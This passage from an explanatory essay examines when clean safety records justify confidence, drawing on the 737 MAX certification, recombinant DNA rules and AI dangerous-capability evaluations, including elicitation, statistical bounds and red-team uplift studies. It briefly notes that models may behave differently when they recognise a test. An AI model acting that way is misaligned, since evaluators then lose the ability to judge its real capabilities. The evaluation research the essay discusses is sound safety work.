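The FAA's handbook also gave no guidance on uncertainty. Analysts sometimes changed one input at a time to see how the result changed, but this was optional and there were no rules for choosing the range. A forecast of 15.4 crashes looks precise to a tenth of a crash, but if the analysts had believed that anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 crews might fail, they should have forecast a range of about 15 to 154 crashes.

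The National Academies also warned about treating connected failures as independent. The probability that two failures both occur is

P(first and second) = P(first) × P(second | first),

where the last term is the probability of the second failure given that the first has happened. It is often higher than the ordinary probability of the second failure, so ignoring the connection makes a system look safer than it is. With MCAS, the first failure was a false sensor reading and the second was a crew that did not recover in time. The same false reading that set off MCAS also filled the cockpit with misleading warnings. Pilots were at their least reliable as a backup when the system most needed one.

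Other industries have better methods. Analysts of nuclear plants break an operator's task into steps, estimate the chance of error at each step from sources such as simulator data, and adjust for training, fatigue and stress. The reviewers recommended that the FAA collect similar data on flight, cabin and maintenance crews. The FAA had only one recognised expert in its own method, and the reviewers' 13 recommendations also included independent review of important assessments and formal training for the people who carry them out.

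### Reforms and court cases

The FAA cleared the MAX to return to service on November 18, 2020, after a 20-month review. Its directive, published in the Federal Register (2020), required new flight-control software, revised crew procedures and a test of the angle-of-attack sensors. The new MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much, so the crew is no longer the only safeguard against a single bad sensor. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required special training for MAX pilots, including simulator training.

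Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the agency's guidance did not adequately address new technology on existing models. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA had still pointed to its record, telling Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* that some version of its certification process had "served us well for over 60 years".

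The FAA has been slow to update how it assesses risk, the change that would have mattered most to the December 2018 forecast. When the inspector general reviewed the agency's risk assessments in 2023, the guidance was a decade old and the FAA still lacked quantified data on how crews perform. The agency accepted all seven of his recommendations, and it has drafted a replacement for its 2011 risk handbook.

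The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation to avoid prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, and a judge rejected a plea deal in 2024. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the charge at the Justice Department's request, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion.

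## Recombinant DNA: a clean record that has held

Challenger, thalidomide and the 737 MAX are well known because they killed or injured people, so they cannot show how often arguments from a clean record fail. Someone looking for three disasters will find them whether one such argument in ten fails or one in ten thousand. Arguments that held up are harder to find because safe outcomes don't prompt official inquiries. The participants in the call before Challenger's launch made a similar mistake when they discussed only the flights with damaged O-rings. To estimate the failure rate, a historian would have to list technologies that people had defended with clean records, without knowing how each turned out, and then count the failures.

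Recombinant DNA is a success to compare with the three failures, though these four cases still don't give a failure rate, especially since all of them are famous. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) because they feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or untreatable infections. By the end of 1978 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, had begun to relax its rules. The harm the biologists feared has still not appeared.

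### Cancer genes in a gut bacterium

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that this might give people cancer, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* He telephoned Berg, who postponed the experiment. Berg later wrote that his group had decided to wait until it could be sure the risk was "nonexistent", which no test could have shown.

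Millions of people had already received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccines. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a January 1973 meeting where scientists reviewed what they knew about the recipients. They saw no change in the rate or type of cancer, though someone would clearly have to do a fuller study eventually. Cancers can take decades to appear, and a dose of virus in a vaccine is different from a gut bacterium that keeps copying the virus's DNA.

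Meanwhile splicing was getting easier. In 1972 biologists isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that had neither. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied.

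Recombinant DNA also had a clean record at that point, since no one was known to have fallen ill from it. The biologists gave that record little weight because they had made only a few recombinant organisms, and nobody had tested whether those could do harm.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the experiments. One working group described three ways DNA from a plant or animal might make a bacterium dangerous: the bacterium might use the new gene to make a poison, the gene might make it more virulent or let it live in new places, or the DNA might pass into the cells of a person, animal or plant and change how those cells behaved. The group had little data on any of these risks, and the experiments that could have provided it were among those the group considered risky.

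Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". He argued for biological containment, using bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped. On the last morning the scientists voted to resume most experiments with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted the moratorium lifted without such categorical restrictions.

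The NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976. These set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required little more than good laboratory practice, while P4 required airlocks, sealed cabinets and decontaminated air. Researchers also had to use weakened organisms suited to the risk. The guidelines also banned some experiments, and the bans still in force in 1981 covered genes for toxins that harm vertebrates and the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. Both at Asilomar and under the guidelines, people who wanted to do the experiments had to give reasons for thinking them safe. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to show that the booster would fail.

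### Why a few years without accidents proved little

By about 1978 biologists had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and had seen no sign of harm. Even if each had been a fair test of the danger, the rule of three would only have put the upper bound on the share of harmful investigations at 1.2%, which is too high if the harm is an epidemic.

Containment was supposed to keep the organisms away from people, so the recombinant DNA experiments were not fair trials of whether the organisms were dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 report to Congress, breaks the feared accident into four steps. A hazardous gene has to get into a microorganism, the organism has to escape, it has to multiply and establish itself somewhere, and it has to produce whatever causes the disease. As with the O-rings, the probabilities of the steps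 multiply.

Suppose bacteria escaped from one experiment in a thousand, and one escape in a hundred caused disease. Then 250 experiments would have a 99.75% chance of causing no disease. If laboratories abandoned containment because of that record, and bacteria then escaped every time, the next 250 experiments would have a 92% chance of causing disease at least once. To justify relaxing the rules, biologists needed to know what would happen after an escape.

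### Experiments designed to produce the harm

From 1975 the NIH paid for tests of whether weakened *E. coli* could survive outside the laboratory. Researchers at the Naval Biosciences Laboratory simulated accidental spills. A group at the University of Michigan tested the bacteria in mice and in cultures that imitated a mouse's gut. A group at Tufts University gave them to mice and human volunteers, and one at the University of Texas tracked them through sewage treatment.

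Some of the results were not reassuring. The bacteria survived in people, in sewage plants and on bench tops at higher levels than expected. Roy Curtiss, who had developed the weakened strains, alerted the NIH to the findings in people.

But bacteria can survive for a while in the gut without settling there or causing disease. In June 1977, 45 specialists in microbiology and infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They concluded that it does not flourish in the human gut, and that nobody had seen the permitted plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry the added genes) spread from it to other *E. coli* there. They also considered experiments in which researchers had tried to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes known to make other bacteria virulent. It had remained harmless. This was much stronger evidence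 than an ordinary experiment that happened to go well, because the researchers had deliberately added the kind of genes people feared a biologist might add by accident.

The best-known test was for cancer risk. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH chose polyoma, a mouse virus that also causes tumours in hamsters, as a worst case. They put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* and exposed animals to the bacteria, including by feeding and injection. In results published in 1979, the live bacteria neither infected mice nor gave hamsters tumours. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that just a few molecules of polyoma DNA can cause tumours when injected directly, and that no known tumour virus infects hamsters more readily. If the bacteria had released working virus, the animals would probably have shown the harm, so the test was better able to detect it than any laboratory's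 accident log.

But in the same experiment, some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did infect animals when researchers injected them without the bacteria. Critics took this as evidence that splicing had given viruses a new way to spread, while most specialists thought bacteria were still far less effective at spreading infection than the virus itself. Members of the NIH's advisory committee also asked whether polyoma was unusual and suggested repeating the work with other viruses, though it wasn't obvious how many would be enough.

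For some hazards, a calculation could replace an experiment. Newspapers had suggested that *E. coli* engineered to make insulin might colonise people and upset their hormones. Participants in a 1980 workshop assumed that such bacteria replaced all the *E. coli* in someone's gut, devoted 30% of their protein production to insulin's precursor, and had every molecule of it absorbed into the blood. They calculated that this would add 0.6 units a day to the 25 to 30 that a healthy body makes, an increase of little more than 2%. The same method did not clear interferon, a protein that doctors were trying against cancer. The bacteria might release about 70 micrograms, as much as the largest daily dose then used in treatment, and no one knew what long exposure would do.

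### Millions of experiments since

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages. It made the first substantial changes at the end of 1978, and in September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt much of the work with *E. coli* K-12. By 1981 scientists could do most experiments with K-12, which accounted for about 80% of the work under the guidelines, at the lowest containment levels. Basic research had also made some of the early fears less plausible. Animal genes contain interruptions that bacterial genes mostly lack, so a bacterium was unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident. Biologists found that DNA moves between species in nature, so moving it in the laboratory was less novel than they had supposed.

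Twenty years after 1975, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" without incident, and that the technology had created no documented hazard to public health. By then, most of these experiments were unregulated, and some were part of high-school courses. Berg and Singer concluded that the people who had seen no risk at all in 1975 were right.

The count supports a slightly weaker claim. A million experiments with no known harm put the upper bound at three harmful experiments per million if all harm would have been noticed, and at 30 per million if only a tenth would have been. Some harm could have gone unnoticed because the guidelines left each institution to decide whether to monitor its workers' health. The drug company Eli Lilly required employees who were ill for more than five days to see a doctor before returning, and Abbott Laboratories looked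 into any recombinant DNA worker's absence of more than a day. Other institutions may have kept no records. A new epidemic would have been hard to miss, but a few extra stomach infections or a slightly higher rate of cancer thirty years later could easily have escaped attention.

Of the four conditions for trusting a clean record, the early experiments best met detection, and the later record has ample exposure. The other two, similar conditions and an unchanged system, held for K-12 but less well for recombinant DNA as a whole. All the early risk experiments used a single genus of bacterium, and biologists soon moved on to yeast, other bacteria, plants and animals. For each new organism, the K-12 record was evidence from a different system, as the older 737s' record was for the MAX. But the NIH kept its bans on the experiments most likely to be dangerous while it relaxed its other restrictions,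 and researchers had tested the bacteria on the assumption that containment had failed, whereas Boeing had not tested ordinary crews against a false activation of MCAS.

### The critics' case

In *Molecular Politics*, the historian of science Susan Wright argues that the tests and meetings, including Falmouth, covered a narrow set of hazards, and that researchers' own interests shaped the decision to relax the rules. Sheldon Krimsky, a lay member of the NIH's advisory committee, made a similar case.

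The tests were narrow. Studies of whether plasmids spread in the gut had not covered anaerobic bacteria, which make up most of the bacteria there. Experts at a 1979 meeting had said that wild *E. coli* would give a more convincing test than the disabled kind, because if plasmids failed to spread from a vigorous strain, they would be unlikely to spread from a weak one. Nobody had done that test when the committee voted for the exemption.

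Many of those involved also had interests at stake. The NIH both funded the research and policed it. *Dealing With Experts*, by members of the activist scientists' group Science for the People, argued that people's judgement of risk depends partly on their material circumstances. Krimsky later surveyed biologists' ties to companies for the group's *Decoding Biotechnology* (1985). Some researchers had a more creditable motive for haste. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, quotes Francis Black of Yale telling the 1973 meeting that anyone who believed in the mission of controlling cancer ought "to accept some risk".

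One episode lends the complaint some support. In December 1979 the committee considered a plan to clone pieces of the foot-and-mouth disease virus and ship them from a secure laboratory on Plum Island, New York, to a company in California. Experts on the proposal told members that the last American outbreak had been in 1929. Krimsky told them only after the vote that there had been another in 1978, next to the Plum Island laboratory.

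Interests can influence which tests people run and which results they mention, but not whether a mouse becomes infected, and other laboratories were free to repeat the polyoma work. Berg and his colleagues had also begun by halting experiments that could have advanced their careers. Given the evidence available in 1979, the critics were right that the committee went further than its tests supported, particularly for organisms other than K-12. Experience in the decades since has supported the committee's judgement about accidents with ordinary laboratory strains, but it provides much less support for treating work on dangerous organisms as equally safe.

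Bird flu is one such organism, because it can kill people even unaltered. The Intercept (2022) describes two laboratory exposures to the H5N1 strain in 2013. The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines allowed home quarantine because both exposures counted as low-risk. Accidents like these are near misses, and K-12's safety record can't be used to predict how many more of them will end safely.

The record also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Researchers tested whether a harmless bacterium would become dangerous by accident, whereas someone who wanted a weapon would start with a dangerous organism and select for harm. The record therefore cannot replace tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment still reported agreement that putting genes for known toxins into bacteria should remain prohibited, because the danger was real. Anyone who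 broke such a ban to make a weapon would try to keep it secret, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

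## How developers argue that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

The biologists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA could point to experiments in which researchers had tried to make bacteria dangerous and failed. AI companies look for similar evidence before they release a model. In a dangerous capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. If the model falls short, the company can argue that it is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if someone tried to make it, which is called an inability argument.

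An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour or on filters that someone might get around. Nobody can trick a model into doing what it cannot do. But the argument requires evidence about everything that people might later try. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) described work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on showing that a model would not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions, and called this "a really hard claim to support".

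### Six steps and what they assume

Developers start with a threat scenario, a description of who might cause harm and how. In a published safety framework, they set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they must apply stronger safeguards. They can't test a model by having it help with a real attack, so they choose a proxy task that needs similar skills. Testers then try to get the model's best performance on that task, which is called elicitation. They score the results, and the developer decides whether the model has reached the threshold. An error at any of these steps can cause the developer to miss a dangerous capability.

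| Step | Assumption | How a dangerous model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The developer has picked the people and methods that matter | The model helps someone else, or in another way |
| Capability threshold | A model below the threshold adds little danger | The model helps a great deal without reaching it |
| Proxy task | A model that could do the harm could also do the task | The task requires something that the harm does not |
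| Elicitation | Testers got as much from the model as determined users will | Users find better prompts or tools |
| Score | Testers made enough attempts and marked them correctly | Successes are too rare to show up, or a marker rejects a working answer |
| Conclusion | The results settle whether the model has reached the threshold | The developer wrongly explains away a worrying result |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is a detailed example. A system card is the report a developer issues with a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

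Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, so its argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability concerns CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The threat scenario for CB-2 is a well-resourced team that would ordinarily have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it instead.

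In this scenario, scarce expertise is the main obstacle. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends the broader measure of how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given the money, materials and skills the actor already has. A team that already has a specialist could still work faster with a good model. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

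A model can also provide a lot of help while staying below the threshold. In its June *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated proxy tasks it had developed with Dyno Therapeutics. Both used unpublished data, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In the first, the model studied RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of other sequences and designed new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. In the second, the model predicted which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus would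 assemble correctly. Anthropic describes these abilities as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel sequences and viral shells, so a clear failure would have been good evidence that the model was below CB-2.

Mythos 5.1 passed the first of the thresholds Anthropic had set for "notable capability" on both tasks. On the RNA task, that meant beating the 75th percentile of the human participants. In one of its eight attempts, the model predicted the scores better than the best human.

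It also met most of the thresholds for CB-1. The exception was a task to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by synthetic DNA companies, where it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic puts little weight on that result because the automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would not. If Anthropic had relied on the test, wrongly rejecting approaches that work could have hidden a real capability.

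The case for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 therefore relied on expert ratings. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model fell below the threshold because it rarely produced new ideas, made overoptimistic plans, sometimes misreported published findings, and presented guesses as firm figures.

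Whether these weaknesses rule out a dangerous capability depends on who is using the model. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. A well-resourced team like the one in the CB-2 scenario might well include such users, even without a world-leading specialist. They could correct a wrong dose or a misread paper more easily than they could come up with the new ideas themselves, so the model's lack of new ideas is the strongest part of Anthropic's case.

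One exercise in the card points the other way. Biologists with PhDs, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the specialists kept a modest edge. But with only five teams, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. Since even that result would not have been strong evidence of a difference, the failure to find one means little.

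### What 50 failed attempts can show

Many tests count how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task. If a model fails all 50 attempts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 6%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all 50 attempts (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), so testers will probably miss the capability. A user who then makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

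How much the user gains depends on whether they can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but someone with 100 plans for growing a virus, only one of them sound, still has to work out which it is.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer chooses a success rate p₀ that would be too high to accept, and starts by assuming that the model's true rate is at least p₀. The developer can reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be unlikely if the assumption were true. If the model never succeeds, the calculation is the same as for the rule of three, and ruling out a success rate of 1% or more requires at least 299 independent attempts.

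A strict test will also fail some models that are below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model's true success rate is 0.1%. A test that makes 299 attempts and allows no successes has a 26% chance of failing this model. If testers instead make 473 attempts and allow one success, they still have no more than a 5% chance of clearing a model at the 1% limit, but a 92% chance of clearing this one. The probability of clearing a model that is below the limit is called the power of the test.

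Testers can use fewer attempts by checking the results as they go. In a sequential probability ratio test, after each attempt they divide the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable success rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. They stop when the ratio is small enough to clear the model or large enough to fail it. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by about 0.991 and each success multiplies it by 10. With the same error rates as the 473-attempt test, testers could clear a model after about 320 attempts if it never succeeded. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that the method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

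Developers also adjust for testing several capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten dangerous capabilities, and testers have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one, the chance of at least one such mistake is 40% when the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten. Clearing each capability then requires 528 attempts without a success, up from 299.

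Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data. They found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims, given the thresholds those claims implied. The evaluations may still have reported the models' failures accurately.

Real tests are usually weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because the attempts are not independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for attempts that come in similar groups. If each group has m attempts and the correlation within a group is ρ, then

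effective number of attempts ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the 50 attempts are really ten at each of five tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task, they count as about 26 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from about 6% to 11%. The number of independent attempts falls further when a person adapts to the model's answers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. If three experts each try this way and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of such attempts that would succeed is 63%.

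A large number of attempts may still cover too few kinds of task. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when success or failure on some tasks supports a claim about a whole family of tasks. When the claim covers several environments, the number of tests required depends on how much those environments differ.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that clean tests are close to worthless. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent, a model that gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass all of them as one that does so 1% of the time. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but tells us little about rare ones.

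Kaur also calculates how much evidence a decision needs. In one example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator would need 915 clean prompts to distinguish a 1% rate from half that rate, and 9,204 to distinguish a 0.1% rate from half of it. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

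### How elicitation changes the result

These calculations treat a model's success rate as fixed, but it varies with how people use the model. The AI safety organisation CeSIA points out in its textbook that a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much. This sets a lower bound on the model's abilities, but an argument that it lacks a capability needs an upper bound.

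Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can be counted as a failure even when the model knows the answer. Testers therefore use "helpful-only" versions, which never received this training or had it removed. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for most of its work with human experts. That version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that it also had worse scientific judgement than the finished model. The weaknesses that supported the CB-2 decision may therefore have been partly due to the version tested. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

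A model's tools and budget also affect how well it performs. On the RNA task, Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of computing and a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. In a second version, it allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight reports from an older model's attempts, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. Anthropic still describes getting the most scientific benefit from models as "a challenging and error-prone process", even for researchers who have long used them.

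A model is more likely to succeed at a task if it gets more attempts. Testers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 1% of the time scores 1% on pass@1, 11% on pass@12 and 26% on pass@30. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared company reports and found that Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking exercises, while OpenAI reported pass@12. Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention using tools or parallel attempts. Scores from different procedures are not comparable, and a low score from a single attempt is weak evidence about what a persistent user could do.

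Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. Evaluators who fine-tune a model are also testing what someone could do with it if its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) were public or stolen. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version with no filters on its answers, and preferably the ability to fine-tune it.

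Testers need such advantages because they have far less time than the public will have after release. No one can try every prompt in a few weeks, and outside testers told Axios that they sometimes had only days with a new model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several groups often shared one connection with a usage cap, which they reached before they could run thorough tests.

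Kaur proposes a way to measure how good the elicitation is, much as safety inspectors slip cracked parts in among sound ones. Testers first try their procedure on a reference model that they know has the capability. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure brings out the harmful result from a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. Finding nothing in n independent runs multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

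((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Suppose a test procedure gets a harmful result from a dangerous model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and from an acceptable one with probability q₀ = 0.1. One run that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If each prompt in a fixed set gets a harmful result from a dangerous model 0.1% of the time, and from an acceptable one half as often, about 4,400 prompts would have to find nothing to reduce the odds as much. But if q₁ stays at 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, so that the procedure gets a harmful result from almost any model, even five runs that find nothing divide the odds by less than eight.

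Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report q₁. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a model's failure on a test is strong or weak evidence that it lacks the capability. The measurement is imperfect because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*.

### Missing explanations in company reports

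*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though their models often score highly, and that they underestimate their models through weak elicitation. One of its examples is OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI did not explain how it reached that judgement or what results would have changed it, so readers could not tell whether the models were just below the threshold or just above it.

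STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, makes such omissions easier to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the standard and found that none described its elicitation procedures in full or stated specific conditions that would prove its conclusion about the model's capabilities wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, lists proper elicitation, suitable controls and allowance for statistical uncertainty among the requirements for a valid assessment, so the industry has already endorsed most of what the critics ask for.

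The September card for Mythos 5.1 improves on this in several ways. Anthropic published the number of attempts on the main CB-2 tasks, the budgets, the scoring scale for experts and its marks for notable capability. But passing those marks did not settle whether the model was over CB-2, and Anthropic did not say how many more passes, or what expert ratings, would have. A top rating from one expert would presumably have counted against its conclusion. Turning a threshold into a test score is hard, as *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* acknowledges, and a bad cut-off could be worse than informed judgement. Even so, stating in advance what would change that judgement would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

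The tests also have limits. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models quickly reach top scores on such tests, and it is unclear what a high score means for someone working in a laboratory. This makes it hard either to infer danger from a high score or to explain why a model with that score could still be safe.

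The 2026 Singapore Consensus similarly concludes that the tests now available across the field cannot establish that a model lacks a particular harmful ability. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, produced this statement of research priorities. They also noted that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. A well-designed test can still show that a capability is much less likely, as Kaur's calculations show, without ruling it out.

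The contributors added that several developers' own tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Those developers can now use the inability argument only for higher thresholds.

### How developers answer the critics

Developers can reply that they don't need to prove that a capability is absent if they leave a large enough safety margin. They can set a warning mark well below the dangerous level, so that their tests would miss a dangerous model only if they badly underestimated it. Anthropic's tasks for CB-2 work roughly this way, since a model could do well on them and still be unable to design a weapon. The margin is useful only while models score below the mark. Once a model passes it, as Mythos 5.1 did, the developer needs harder tests or must rely on judgement.

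Another reply is that developers do not rely on a single test. Anthropic combined automated tasks with expert ratings and the team exercise, and said that the automated results alone were not enough for a decision. Three tests that each miss a dangerous model half the time would all miss it only one time in eight if their errors were independent, but still half the time if the same fault caused every miss. The experts and the teams in the exercise generally used the same early version of Mythos 5.1, so a fault in that version could have affected both results.

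Developers also use comparisons between models as evidence. Anthropic (2026) concluded in June that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research, because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument relies on another model's record, but inferring from a stronger model to a weaker one is safer than Boeing's inference from old 737s to a new control system. It still holds only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold and Sonnet 5 has no special strength that the tests missed.

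The best reply is that developers can act as though a model is dangerous when they are unsure. A false negative does less harm if safeguards are already in place. Anthropic did this when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1. It also restricted access to some of the model's biological research abilities, even though it had placed the model below CB-2. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, assessed danger by considering its models' capabilities together with its protective measures.

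This approach deals with much of the critics' objection, but biologists whom Anthropic has not vetted lose some legitimate help. The company also has to prove that its safeguards hold against people trying to get round them, rather than that the model is unable to help those people.

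## Biological weapons: trials that found little or no help from AI

Most of the tests behind Anthropic's decisions measure what a model can do, but the worry is what people could do with its help. An uplift study measures this by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The best-known early studies in biology found no statistically significant benefit, and many readers took that to mean there was none. By mid-2025, AI companies were adding safeguards because they could not rule out a benefit. The results of the largest laboratory trial so far are compatible with both positions.

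### Two null results in January 2024

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an exercise in which researchers played attackers (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three each had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had a language model as well. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) on biology and on operations, and RAND combined the two scores into one for viability.

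Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues gave no interval for the difference of −0.22, but the 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures is about −1.2 to +0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, moving it from "untenable" to "problematic" on the scoring scale. The exercise could not rule out such a gain, because the researchers estimated that it could detect only differences of about one point or more.

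The exercise was insensitive mainly because the teams differed so much from each other. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team of people experienced with language models. Judging from its chat logs, the team seems to have earned that score by reading scientific papers carefully rather than through the model's help. Its plan had also skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore tested the models with their safeguards and did not show what the same models could do without them.

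Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models available in summer 2023, but also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". An online forum post left out this caution in its title, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, although its author pointed out how much the results depended on who was in each team. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND had presented the exercise as showing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning.

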